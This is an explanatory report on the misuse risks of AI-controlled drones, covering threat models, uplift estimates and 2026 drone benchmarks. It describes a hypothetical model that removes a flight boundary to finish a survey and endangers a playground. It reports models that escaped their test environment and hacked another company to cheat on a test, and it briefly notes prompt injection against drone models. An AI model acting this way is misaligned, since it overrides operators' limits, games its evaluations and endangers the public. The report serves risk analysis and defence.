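# Malicious use of AI-controlled drones: cyberattacks, hostile operators and misaligned AI

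## How AI controls a drone, and three ways this can lead to harm

An AI-controlled drone is an uncrewed aircraft for which an AI model directs some or all of the flight or task, or wrote the flight software. Simpler automation has long let small drones hold themselves level, follow a list of map points and fly home when the radio link fails. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) dates the newer change to about 2022, when researchers began to show that large language models, the technology behind chat assistants, could turn a goal in ordinary words into a program for a robot. Such models can now write flight software, pick out a person in a video feed and choose where an aircraft goes next.

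This ability can lead to harm in three ways. In a takeover, someone gains control of a drone, or of the systems that command it, without its owner's permission. A hostile operator is a person or group that uses its own drone with harmful intent. A misaligned AI pursues an aim its developer or user did not intend. Each of these begins at a different point in the system, so this section first describes the system's parts.

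### The parts of the system

The most familiar type of small drone has four rotors, each with its own motor. It carries inertial sensors that measure rotation and acceleration, a compass, a barometer for height, a satellite positioning receiver and sometimes a sensor that measures distance to the ground or to a wall. The documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lists the camera separately as payload. A drone can fly without a camera but needs one to look for things.

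The autopilot is the onboard software that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out movement commands. In PX4's description, an estimator first uses the sensor readings to calculate the drone's likely position and tilt. A controller then compares that estimate with the intended position and calculates a correction, which a mixer converts into a separate command for each motor. Most of the inertial sensor drivers take 1,000 readings a second and pass on results 250 times a second, far too fast for a person to supervise individual corrections.

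Many drones carry a second, more powerful computer for demanding tasks such as image processing. According to PX4's *Companion Computers*, this computer usually also handles the connections to the ground and the cloud, while the core flight and safety code runs on the autopilot.

A drone typically has two links to its human operators. The first connects it to a hand-held remote control, which lets a pilot fly it manually. The second connects it to a ground control station, the computer or app an operator uses to plan, monitor and command a flight. The station sends commands to the drone, and the drone sends back its position, battery level and speed, over Wi-Fi, a dedicated radio or a mobile network. Most open-source drones exchange these messages in a standard format called MAVLink.

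An AI model can connect to a drone through a remote server that sits between the operator and the aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke built one such server, described in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026). It gives a language model 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a coordinate, and converts the model's choices into MAVLink messages. Before such interfaces, every pairing of a model with a type of drone needed its own engineering, but now a user can change the model and keep the same aircraft.

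### What AI does before and during a flight

AI can write a drone's control software before the drone takes off. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had commercial AI models write an entire ground control station of about 10,000 lines, with a live map and buttons for takeoff and landing. He wrote none of the code. When something failed, he pasted the error message back and asked for a fix. The project took about 100 hours of his time, much of it spent waiting for replies, compared with roughly 2,000 hours of student work on a similar earlier system. The comparison is rough, because Burke estimated the 2,000 hours from course credits and already had experience from the first project, but the twentyfold difference is large enough that even a considerable error would not erase it.

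Speed hardly matters in this role because the drone is not flying yet. Close human attention matters a great deal, but the AI's work may not get it. Burke tested the program on the bench and in flight without reading it line by line, and one version did not take off properly on command. He called flying such unchecked code dangerous, and he flew the drone over an empty field with a manual remote control at hand.

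AI can also interpret camera images during the flight. In tests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran with the evaluation company Andon Labs, the software had to find one person in the drone's video and mark them with a box in each frame. A second routine used the box to keep the person in the middle of the picture. The image software has to keep up with the video, or the box trails behind the person. The operator has to notice when the box is on the wrong person. Krishnan and Ting argue for separating the interpretation of images from the interpretation of words, so that when a drone follows the wrong car, the operator can see whether the system misread the request or lost the car. Their design proposal reports no test results.

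The most demanding role is issuing commands in real time. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a model one camera frame, the user's instruction and a record of its last five actions. Before receiving the next frame, the model had to return a single action: fly toward a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare that it had arrived. The large commercial models took between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds per action, which is quick enough for a parked car but often too slow for anything that moves. With a real drone, the radio and video links add more delay. Long jobs are also difficult. In *MissionBench*, a set of 120 simulated missions such as inspections and patrols, even the best of 22 models completed fewer than 35 per cent.

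Language models also have no sense of elapsed time. Ramos Silva and Burke had to add a function for waiting, because without it a model would order the first leg of the route immediately after takeoff and fly the drone into the ground. On every real flight they also kept a human safety pilot ready to take over by radio, so each drone required one person's full attention. Krishnan and Ting report that military units in recent wars also typically need one person per drone, and their proposal aims to let one operator direct several.

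### A roof inspection from request to motors

Suppose a surveyor wants to photograph a church roof using a system like the one Ramos Silva and Burke built. The table shows how one command passes through the system.

| Stage | What happens | What the surveyor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The surveyor types the job in plain words. An application sends it to the AI model with a list of the available functions. | Reword or cancel it. Nothing has moved. |
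| Model's reply | After a second or more, the model asks for one function, such as a climb to 20 metres. | Reject it, if the application waits for approval. |
| Server | A runtime check, which is independent of the model, tests the command against fixed rules. The server then sends it on as a MAVLink message. | Very little now. The time to set height limits and boundaries was before the flight. |
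| Link | Radio, Wi-Fi or a mobile network carries the message to the aircraft. | Send a competing order to hold, land or return. |
| Autopilot | The software turns the new height into tilt and thrust, and these into a command for each motor. | Take over with the hand-held remote control. |

The drone climbs and reports its height, and the model requests the next step. The surveyor's best chances to prevent a mistake come early. The remote control comes last and can only stop a mistake that has already begun, but it is the most dependable of these options because it works even if the model and the server fail.

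Disconnecting the AI model does not necessarily stop the flight. If the autopilot already has a complete route, it can continue alone. In a simulation by Ramos Silva and Burke, a survey flight of almost 38 minutes continued even though the program that had started it was unavailable for four minutes. If the link to the aircraft itself fails, the autopilot normally hovers or flies home, following a preset rule.

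The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes automatic drones from autonomous ones in its 2020 page *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* An automatic drone flies a route that the operator set beforehand, and the remote pilot must be able to step in if something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone uses AI to handle unforeseen events and flies safely without a pilot. EU rules allow automatic drones in every category, but allow autonomous drones only in the stricter "specific" and "certified" categories. The remaining category, "open", covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation.

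The church roof flight fits neither description well, because the model picks each step as it goes while a person stands ready to interrupt. Ramos Silva and Burke use a finer, five-level scale devised by Yuan and colleagues. At the lowest level, the language model only translates a request into a form that other software can use. At the fourth level, where Ramos Silva and Burke place their own flights, it commands a real aircraft under the supervision of a human safety pilot.

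Cost could push drones up that scale. Anthropic compares them to AI coding tools, whose users at first approved nearly every action but within months let the tools work through long tasks with little intervention. Once a model flies reliably, Anthropic expects operators to feel pressure to treat human oversight as an expense. This prediction rests on an analogy that may not hold, because a crash costs more than a software bug. Still, the surveyor who has watched fifty uneventful inspections will probably watch the next one less closely.

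### Open-weight and closed models

Where an AI model runs determines who else can intervene. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, record them or suspend the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and run the model without the developer's supervision.

Drone operators can have ordinary reasons to prefer an open-weight model. It works without an internet connection and keeps flight data and camera images away from an outside company. It also stays available, whereas one provider withdrew a model during Ramos Silva and Burke's study. Ramos Silva and Burke ran four small open-weight models on a consumer laptop, and each model attempted the simulated missions once.

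Owners can also retrain these models for a particular job. Park and colleagues took a very small open model that had never completed a task and trained it on synthetic examples of drone actions. It then needed only 0.6 seconds per action, and a model of its size fits in the memory of a computer that a drone can carry. In simulation it succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts, about half the rate of the best commercial model. With a real drone it succeeded in 55 per cent, ahead of both commercial models that the team flew. Each model made only twenty real flights, so that ranking could easily change, but the speed advantage is less likely to. The retrained model's ability was narrow, though. When it had to direct four drones through other models, it succeeded in one of 30 attempts, while the best commercial model succeeded in 28.

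The developer of a closed model has less oversight of a drone when the model only writes software for it. Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed 22 earlier systems that connect language models to drones. In twelve of them, the model produces a program, a flight plan or an interpretation of the request once, and then has no part in the flight. The developer can refuse the request to write a program, but once the program is delivered, it runs without sending the model any further requests that the developer could refuse.

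### Three pathways, and how they differ from accidents

The church roof drone can illustrate all three pathways. The examples are hypothetical.

In a takeover, someone without the owner's permission uses the drone to cause harm that the owner doesn't want. For example, an outsider could steal a surveyor's password to the ground control station and send the drone into traffic, when the surveyor only wanted photographs. A takeover can also happen without the password, if the outsider plants a message that misleads the AI model into giving the same order.

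A hostile operator already controls the drone and intends the harm, so he doesn't need to steal a password. For example, a man buys a similar drone, has an AI model write software that makes it follow a particular person, and uses it to stalk a former partner. Securing the drone against intruders would not help the victim, because every component, including the AI, works as designed. The operator could also be a legitimate authority, and Anthropic warns of such authorities overreaching with this kind of surveillance.

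In the misaligned AI case, the surveyor asks a model to finish the survey before dark. A flight boundary keeps the drone from the last corner of the roof, so the model removes the boundary and sends the drone low over a playground. The AI system controls the flight, and the danger arises because it pursues an aim that neither the surveyor nor the developer intended, which is to complete the job even if that endangers people. Nobody has broken into the system, and no person wants the harm.

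In an accident, no person is hostile and the AI has no unintended aim. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 flew a drone into a wall because its map showed a doorway there. Ramos Silva and Burke found five places in their own code where confusion about how to measure altitude had turned "20 metres above home" into an order to fly underground. Correct information would have prevented both errors, but not the playground incident, in which the model had an accurate record of the boundary and removed it. After a real crash, investigators may find it hard to tell these cases apart because the damage looks the same. They would need a record of what information the model received and what orders it gave.

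### Why rescue and stalking need the same abilities

Technology is dual-use when the same capability can be used for good or harm. For example, a rescue team might send a drone into a damaged building to find a missing person. The team needs a map of the rooms, the drone's position on that map, a path between obstacles, a way to recognise the person on camera and a way to keep them in view. A stalker needs the same five things. Drone-Bench, Andon Labs' test of AI-written drone software, has one task for each.

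Anthropic notes that known algorithms exist for all five, and that the hard part is choosing them, adapting them to the place and making them work together in flight. An AI model that does this work saves a rescue team weeks of engineering, and it would do the same for the stalker. A developer whose model refused all such requests would turn away the rescuers too, but if the model accepts the requests, the developer has to rely on what users say about their purpose, and users can lie. The two flights differ in whether the person wants to be found and whether the searcher has any right to look, and neither the software nor the camera image shows this.

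## How threat models for drones are built

The same software can serve a rescuer or a stalker, so the danger depends on what AI can do with a drone, who uses the drone, what they want and what obstacles they face. A threat model sets out who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what could stop them.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for a drone has seven parts. The actor is the person, group or AI system that causes the harm, and the aim is what the actor wants to achieve. Access means the equipment, accounts and permissions the actor has, and ability means the skill to use them. The steps are everything that has to happen before the harm occurs. Obstacles are anything that can make a step fail. The consequence is the harm, including who suffers it and how badly.

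The table fills in these parts for the three hypothetical cases from the previous section.

| Part | Takeover | Hostile operator | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An outsider | A man with his own drone | The AI model directing a roof survey |
| Aim | To endanger people on a road | To follow a former partner | To finish the survey, even if that endangers people |
| Access | None, until he steals a password | Owns the drone and can use an AI model | The surveyor has given it control of the flight |
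| Ability | Can operate a ground control station | Can fly, but cannot write tracking software | Can choose a route and change flight limits |
| Steps | Get in, take command, redirect the drone | Obtain the software, find the person, keep them in view | Reach the boundary, remove it, fly on |
| Obstacles | Login security, the surveyor's remote control | An AI developer's refusal, the law, witnesses | A runtime check, the surveyor's remote control |
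| Consequence | A crash or injury | Fear and loss of privacy, possibly violence | Injury at the playground |

The cases differ most in access. The outsider has to gain it, so a stronger login could prevent the attack. The surveyor gave the misaligned model its access and could have withheld the function that changes the boundary. The stalker owns everything he needs except the software, so only the AI developer, the police and the people around him could stop him.

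*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that AI developers write down much the same things before they train a model: who might misuse it, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how far the model would help with each task, and what harm would result. The draft covers only deliberate misuse of large, general-purpose models, so it excludes the playground case and probably also a small model that someone has retrained to fly a drone.

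Each threat model describes one route to harm, and there are many routes. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack to get 560 possible scenarios for cyberattacks alone. They suggest keeping the scenarios that resemble past cases or where AI would plausibly help attackers most. They also add some with new features, because past cases cannot include anything that AI makes possible for the first time.

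### What researchers expected in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was an early attempt to describe how AI-controlled drones could be used maliciously. It covered technology that already existed or that its 26 authors thought plausible within five years. Groups such as Islamic State had already carried out attacks with cheap hobby drones, but people piloted them. The paper predicted that AI would change who could carry out such attacks and on what scale.

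*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that people with little skill would be able to carry out attacks that had required experts. One person might launch many drones at once, and a swarm might coordinate faster than any human team could. Attackers could also be far away during the attack, which would make them harder to identify and perhaps more willing to act. The paper offered these scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might prove impossible or never happen.

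Later evidence partly supports the expectation about skill. AI greatly reduced the time Burke needed to build a ground control station, but he already had experience, so his project does not show what an inexperienced attacker could achieve.

The evidence on scale is mixed. The best commercial model in Park and colleagues' tests could usually direct four drones, but the military units that Krishnan and Ting describe still typically needed one person per drone.

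The clearest confirmation concerns hacking. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, but they expected such attacks soon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that AI would be able to hack, but they considered only harm that a person or organisation intends, which excludes this case.

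Brundage and colleagues' broader forecast about drones is harder to check. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which announced their 2018 report, described a forecast of rapid growth in drone misuse "during the next decade", which runs until 2028. Growth by then would not by itself confirm that AI had contributed. They named falling hardware prices as a separate cause, and cheaper drones would lead to more misuse even if AI had made no progress.

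### The drone as target and as means

Two years later, the US research organisation RAND published a narrower framework, *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones* (Best, Schmid and colleagues, 2020). It sorts threats by whether the drone is the target of a cyberattack or the means of one, and by whether the drone belongs to a friendly operator or an adversary.

A friendly drone can be the target of an attack, as when an outsider takes over a police drone, or an adversary's drone can be the means, as when a criminal flies one close to an office to break into its wireless network. The framework also covers a government's own operations, such as taking control of an adversary's drone or using a friendly one to collect data from an adversary's network.

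Defences differ depending on whether a drone is the target of an attack or the means of one. An owner protects a drone by securing the aircraft and everything that commands it. An office worried about someone else's drone cannot control the aircraft, so it has to secure its own network. A single attack can require both kinds of defence. The US agency responsible for critical infrastructure uses drones for inspections, and Best and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised one could use it to damage the structure under inspection.

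Best and colleagues recommend examining a system first as its defender and then as its attacker. The defender works through six kinds of threat, known by their initials as STRIDE:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone or something else
- tampering with the system or its data
- repudiation, or denying responsibility for an action
- information disclosure to people who should not have it
- denial of service, which makes the system unavailable
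- elevation of privilege, or doing things without permission

The attacker's view divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information to the final harmful action. Because each stage depends on the one before, the defender has a chance to notice the attack at every stage, and an attack noticed early is easier to put right.

In most of the documented and proposed attacks that the RAND team reviewed, the drone was the target; it was rarely the means of attack. Most of the attacks required little technical sophistication, and even expensive drones were vulnerable. These counts do not show how often each kind of attack happens in practice, because many of the cases were demonstrations by university researchers, who choose what to study and publish. The team did not estimate the relative likelihood of the attacks.

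The framework suits the takeover pathway best. It covers attacks on computers, so it leaves out a stalker who flies his own drone and an AI model that endangers people while using permissions its operator gave it.

### What AI adds

RAND's categories do not separate the danger AI creates from the danger that already existed. The terms "uplift" and "marginal risk" help make this distinction. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other means available to them. Marginal risk is the additional risk from a particular AI model.

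Musheno explains the idea with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A high gate is hard to reach, but the harm behind it is not necessarily worse. The ladder is the skills, money, equipment and access the actor already has, and AI may supply some of the missing rungs. The actor's distance to harm is whatever still separates him from the gate.

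The same AI model can therefore help one person a great deal and another hardly at all. A robotics engineer who wants to follow someone with a drone can already write the software, so AI only saves her time. For a man who can fly a drone but can't program, the same help may supply the one thing he lacks. In other cases the obstacle is physical, and better flight software doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues point out that anyone planning an attack with a dangerous payload has to obtain the payload as well as the drone, and that developed countries restrict access to explosive materials.

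This is why CSIS recommends measuring how much AI helps a given actor, as well as whether a model passes a test. Musheno's examples from biology show that AI's help with a written task may not carry over to practical work. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 people did the practical work in a laboratory, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the stages involved. That trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones might do better.

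A comparable drone study would give some people an AI model and others only the tools they already had, then compare how far each group got with a whole task. The model's programming test score would be one piece of evidence in the comparison. Musheno also wants evaluators to record which physical constraints remain and whether the same ability helps defenders.

### A calculation with five steps

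An example with invented numbers shows why the remaining obstacles matter so much. Suppose a harm requires five steps and each succeeds half the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.1 per cent. If two of the steps involve writing software and AI raises the chance of success for each of them to 90 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10.1 per cent.

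The second version is the same except that one of the other three steps is physical, such as obtaining a restricted item, and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time.

| | All other steps at 50% | One material step at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Chance when AI raises two software steps to 90% | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Ratio | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 70 | 14 |

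The ratio is the same because AI makes each of the two software steps 1.8 times as likely to succeed, regardless of the other steps, and 1.8 × 1.8 is 3.24. But the absolute risk is five times lower when the material step is difficult. Reporting only that AI more than triples the chance of success would be accurate in both cases but would omit this difference, which matters most to potential victims.

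Even if both software steps in the table always succeeded, the totals would rise only to 12.5 and 2.5 per cent, because the other steps would still fail as often as before. In the first version, defenders could cancel the entire effect of AI by cutting the success rate of one of those other steps from 50 to about 15 per cent, without changing the AI model.

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the chance of success by the number of attempts and the harm each success causes. They split the number of attempts into the number of actors and how often each one tries, because AI could affect either. If AI made the work so much easier that twice as many people tried, the number of successes in both versions would rise by a factor of about 6.5 instead of 3.24.

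The answer also depends on what counts as "without AI". Murray and colleagues start from an actor who uses little or no AI. NIST recommends comparing a new model with the tools an actor already has, including existing AI models. Suppose an open-weight model already raises the chance of success at both software steps to 90 per cent, and a company releases another model that does the same. The new model more than triples the overall chance of success compared with using little or no AI, but adds nothing for an actor who already has the open-weight model.

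NIST's comparison works for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it can hide a gradual increase in the chance of a successful attack. If four successive models each raised the success rate of both software steps by ten percentage points, taking each step from 50% to 90%, no single release would multiply the overall chance of success by more than 1.44, but the four together would multiply it by 3.24.

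Neither comparison works well for misaligned AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no AI-free baseline, because the harm cannot occur until someone uses an AI system. For the roof survey, a sensible substitute might be the same job flown by a human pilot or along a fixed route.

### When the steps affect one another

Multiplying the five figures is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. In practice, steps often affect one another. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), gives the example of an attacker who gathers information before a cyberattack. He will almost certainly find something, but the quality of what he finds affects his chances of success at later steps. If AI improves the information he gathers, a model that treats the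 steps as independent may miss the benefit entirely.

A shared cause, such as the actor's skill, can matter even more. Suppose half of all actors are experts who succeed at each of the five steps 90 per cent of the time, and the other half are beginners who succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 per cent. But the experts complete all five steps 59 per cent of the time and the beginners almost never do, so the overall rate is about 30 per cent, nearly ten times the 3.1 per cent found by multiplying the five averages. Separate threat models for experts and beginners would avoid this error.

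Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, and they leave out any step that would count the same failure twice. They ask experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest, and a best guess. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges to produce a spread of possible results. To check whether their reviewers were paying attention, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, working in his own field.

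Obstacles can also depend on one another. In the roof survey, if a runtime check and a human supervisor both rely on the same faulty altitude reading, both will miss a dangerous descent. A calculation that treats these two protections as independent will overstate how safe the flight is.

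## What tests show AI models can do with a drone

The five-step calculation above used invented success rates. Measured rates are scarce, but during 2026 several teams tested how well AI models write drone software or fly a drone directly. The most detailed test of AI-written drone software is Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs built in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic reported the results in mid-2026 as part of Project Pilot, its work on whether AI models can use a drone.

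### Finding and following one person

Project Pilot tested AI models on a single task, a simple form of aerial surveillance in which a four-rotor drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The model writes software before the flight, and that software, rather than the model, steers the drone.

An earlier Anthropic project, in which a robot dog had to fetch a beach ball, used only physical equipment, and every trial had to be set up. For Drone-Bench, Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks and reproduced each in simulation, where a model can make many attempts quickly. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, then tried the whole job with a real drone.

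| Sub-task | What the software has to do | Best simulated result | Fable 5 with the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles | About 47% of baseline | Mapped a doorway where there was a wall |
| Localise | Work out the drone's position on the map from its camera view | Reached baseline | Suffered from errors in the map |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for drift | Reached baseline | Could not fly between rooms |
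| Detect | Find the right person in the video, using a reference photo | Reached baseline | Better than baseline |
| Follow | Keep that person in view at a steady distance | Reached baseline | Better than baseline |

Andon Labs' staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, set the baseline. They used coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) to develop an algorithm for each sub-task, and together the algorithms completed the whole job. A model passes a sub-task if its software does at least as well as the staff's algorithm.

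A model that reaches 100 per cent of baseline has therefore matched a capable team with modern tools, though it may still make mistakes. A team of specialists could probably set a higher standard. The baseline also shows that people and AI together could already do everything in the table. Drone-Bench measures whether a model can do the same work without people, and Anthropic expects pressure to reduce human oversight once models can.

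Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o (2024) to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every sub-task. They did best at detecting and following, and worst at reconstructing the office and locating the drone within it. An Anthropic model got the top result, but Andon Labs ran the evaluations and Anthropic has had no access to the benchmark, so it could not have trained a model on the answers.

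Part of Fable 5's advantage seems to come from checking its work before submitting it. In one attempt it needed to know the tilt of the drone's camera, which nobody had given it. It found the lines of grout between the floor tiles in a video, extended them to the point where they appeared to meet, and calculated the tilt to within four degrees. In another attempt it built a rough copy of the simulated room to try out its program first. The copy did not match the test room, but it exposed some simple mistakes.

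### Why one weak step stops the whole flight

Fable 5 reached the baseline for navigation in simulation but could not get a real drone from one room to the next, because the steps depend on one another. The drone finds its position by comparing its camera view with the map, and it plans its path on the same map. A false doorway on Fable 5's map therefore led the drone into a wall. Fable 5 is skilled at recognising and following people, but it cannot use that skill when the drone never reaches the room where the person is.

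Anthropic concludes that reconstruction is the one missing skill, and that once a model can do it, the whole job will suddenly become possible. Tests of complete flights alone would then show years of failure followed by abrupt success, even though the separate skills had improved gradually. This is a good reason to test the steps separately, but Anthropic's forecast is less certain because the other four steps are not yet reliable.

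The models were unreliable. Over ten simulated runs, models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but Fable 5's average run reached it on only three.

A best-of-ten score can make a model look much more dependable than it is. A model that passes a sub-task in one attempt out of five has about an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Even a model that passes once in 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of at least one pass in ten. A complete flight will usually succeed less often than any single step, because every step has to work in the same attempt.

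Anthropic estimates that average performance trails best performance by about six months. Fable 5's average in mid-2026 roughly matched the best single runs of earlier models at the start of the year. If that delay stayed the same, average performance would reach the baseline on four sub-tasks around the end of 2026. The estimate is based on one benchmark's history, so the delay could easily be longer or shorter for other tasks.

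The relevant figure depends on the user. An engineer with time to test ten programs in simulation can reuse the best one. A rescue team that needs working software immediately for an unfamiliar building should expect a result closer to the average.

### How far the office results reach

All the Drone-Bench results come from one office floor plan, with slow drones and only a few people. Andon Labs did not test outdoors or in large crowds. Anthropic regards the results as a real signal of how models' abilities are developing, but says that judging operational capability would take more varied and realistic experiments.

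All 15 models tested in Drone-Bench are closed, so it gives no direct evidence about open-weight models. It also does not include more recent models such as Claude Opus 5. Each generation has so far done better than the last, so the mid-2026 scores probably understate what the newest models can do.

Expensive equipment does not seem to be necessary. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, a brief on an NBC News article, describes a consumer drone that followed a person around a house, recognising them by their face and passing through doorways. Widely available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies wrote its software. The brief attributes the result to "a new evaluation", which could be Drone-Bench or closely related work, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It also gives no success rate, so it shows that such a flight is possible but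 not how often it works.

Specialists can already build drones that do much more than follow someone around an office. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin professor demonstrates AI-powered drone that follows person through dense forest* reports on a drone from Aniket Bera's laboratory at Purdue University in the United States. The drone followed a moving person between trees without GPS or an existing map, and when a trunk hid the person, its software predicted which way they were likely to go. Bera's evidence is a 44-second video, and nobody has publicly tested the drone in a rescue. Engineers designed it for this purpose, partly with open-source tools, so it doesn't show that an AI model could write equivalent software. It does show that Drone-Bench's flights are slow and indoors more because of how the test was designed than because of any limit of small drones.

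### Can AI also write the autopilot?

Software that finds and follows a person still depends on the drone's autopilot. In early 2026, Holder, an aerospace autonomy engineer, tested whether models could write the autopilot too. His benchmark, DroneBench, is unrelated to Andon Labs' test, which has almost the same name.

Holder set four tasks. The first was to work out how an unfamiliar system responds to commands and then control it. In the second, the model had to estimate a drone's position and speed from patchy sensor readings. The third was to write a controller that flies a drone from one place to another even if the drone is 10 per cent heavier or lighter than expected. The last was to train a second AI model to choose a direction of travel from an image.

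Claude Opus 4.6 passed each task at least some of the time. Holder estimates that Claude models went from 20 to 60 per cent capable at these tasks in three months. Most of the tasks had taken him an hour or two, and he would have expected models to succeed nearly 80 per cent of the time on ordinary programming work of that length. He suspects that good drone code is scarcer in the models' training data because much of it belongs to defence companies that cannot publish it.

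These scores are encouraging, but the problems were small and simple. All the tests ran in simulation, and Holder himself calls the benchmark close to the easiest possible version. The image task used clear arrows to show the way, and each model attempted it only once because it was expensive to run. Holder concluded that Opus 4.6 had the necessary knowledge but could not yet design a complete controller from scratch, mainly because it lost coherence over long jobs. Burke had already flown a real drone with a ground control station written by AI, but the drone still relied on a conventional autopilot.

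### Writing the program or flying the drone

An AI model might not need the five fixed steps of Drone-Bench to fly a drone. It could look at the camera image and choose one movement at a time, much as someone looking for a friend in a building walks around, avoiding the furniture, without first mapping every room.

Andon Labs found that when models commanded every movement, they were very bad at it and the drone was far too slow to follow anyone. A model has to produce a new reply for each movement, whereas a program written in advance can react to each new video frame immediately. But the program can handle only situations that its author, human or AI, planned for, while a model in command can interpret something unexpected, such as a sign on a closed door.

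DroneCATS, the benchmark by Park and colleagues, tests live command directly. The model can move the drone only by returning one action at a time, and no separate planner corrects its choices. In the main simulation, each flight has one target, such as a cyclist, a black car or a chair, and typically starts about 16 metres from it. The target is in view or behind the drone, and stationary or moving. Ten models each made 160 flights.

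Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Park and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash on 40 of their own flights using the agent design from *MissionBench*, the simulated inspection and patrol test. The model succeeded in 13 flights with that design, compared with 22 with the DroneCATS design. The borrowed design did worse on searching and tracking, which *MissionBench* does not include.

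For the same reason, older results are a poor baseline for measuring progress. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FlySearch* tested models on finding a described object in a simulated forest or city, again by ordering one movement after another. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at about 40 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 27 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 64 per cent on DroneCATS, but it flew different routes to different targets, so the two percentages do not show how much Google's models improved.

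### Reaching the target and failing anyway

To succeed in DroneCATS, a model has to declare that it has arrived while the target is in view and within five metres outdoors or 2.5 metres indoors. Park and colleagues give no credit for reaching the target without declaring it, because a drone might pass nearby by chance. Similarly, a drone searching for a missing hiker has to report when it finds them.

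In one test, the models had to fly a drone to a cyclist 20 metres away. Gemini 3.7 Flash brought the drone within range on its seventh action and declared arrival at once. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small open-weight model, needed 28 actions to do the same and then got even closer, to 1.7 metres. But it never declared arrival, and the drone drifted away again and was 11 metres from the cyclist when time ran out.

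The table compares how often models came within range with how often they succeeded.

| Model | Came within range | Succeeded | Declarations of arrival per flight | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.5% | 64.4% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 65.0% | 57.5% | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 55.0% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.2% | 46.2% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 40.6% | 39.4% | 39.4 | 1.0 |
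| Small open model, retrained | 32.5% | 31.2% | 12.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | 63.1% | 21.2% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Small open model, before retraining | 26.2% | 0% | 0 | 0.6 |

Qwen3.5-9B came within range of the target about as often as the much stronger Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Google's model for robots, but succeeded about a third as often. It could evidently fly to the target but failed to apply the rule for declaring arrival, which the instructions stated at the start. Park and colleagues found that models with high scores on SysBench, a separate test of obeying standing instructions through a long conversation, also turned a much larger share of their approaches into successes. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order, but it covers only nine models, and SysBench is in Chinese while the drone instructions were in English.

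The scoring rule does not penalize false declarations of arrival. The flight continues until the model makes a correct one or time runs out. Qwen3.5-27B turned almost every approach into a success, but it declared arrival an average of 39 times per flight. In a smaller set of 28 flights in another simulator, it declared arrival in 27 and was out of range in 23 of those. In a real search, someone would have to check all the false alarms. The retrained model's success rate calls for some caution for the same reason, although it made far fewer declarations, at 12 per flight.

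Small differences in the success column mean little. When Park and colleagues repeated all the flights, a model's score on a given type of task changed by five percentage points on average and by as much as 20. The strong commercial models are clearly ahead of the small open ones, but repeating the tests could easily reverse the order of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and GPT-5.

### Slow decisions and moving targets

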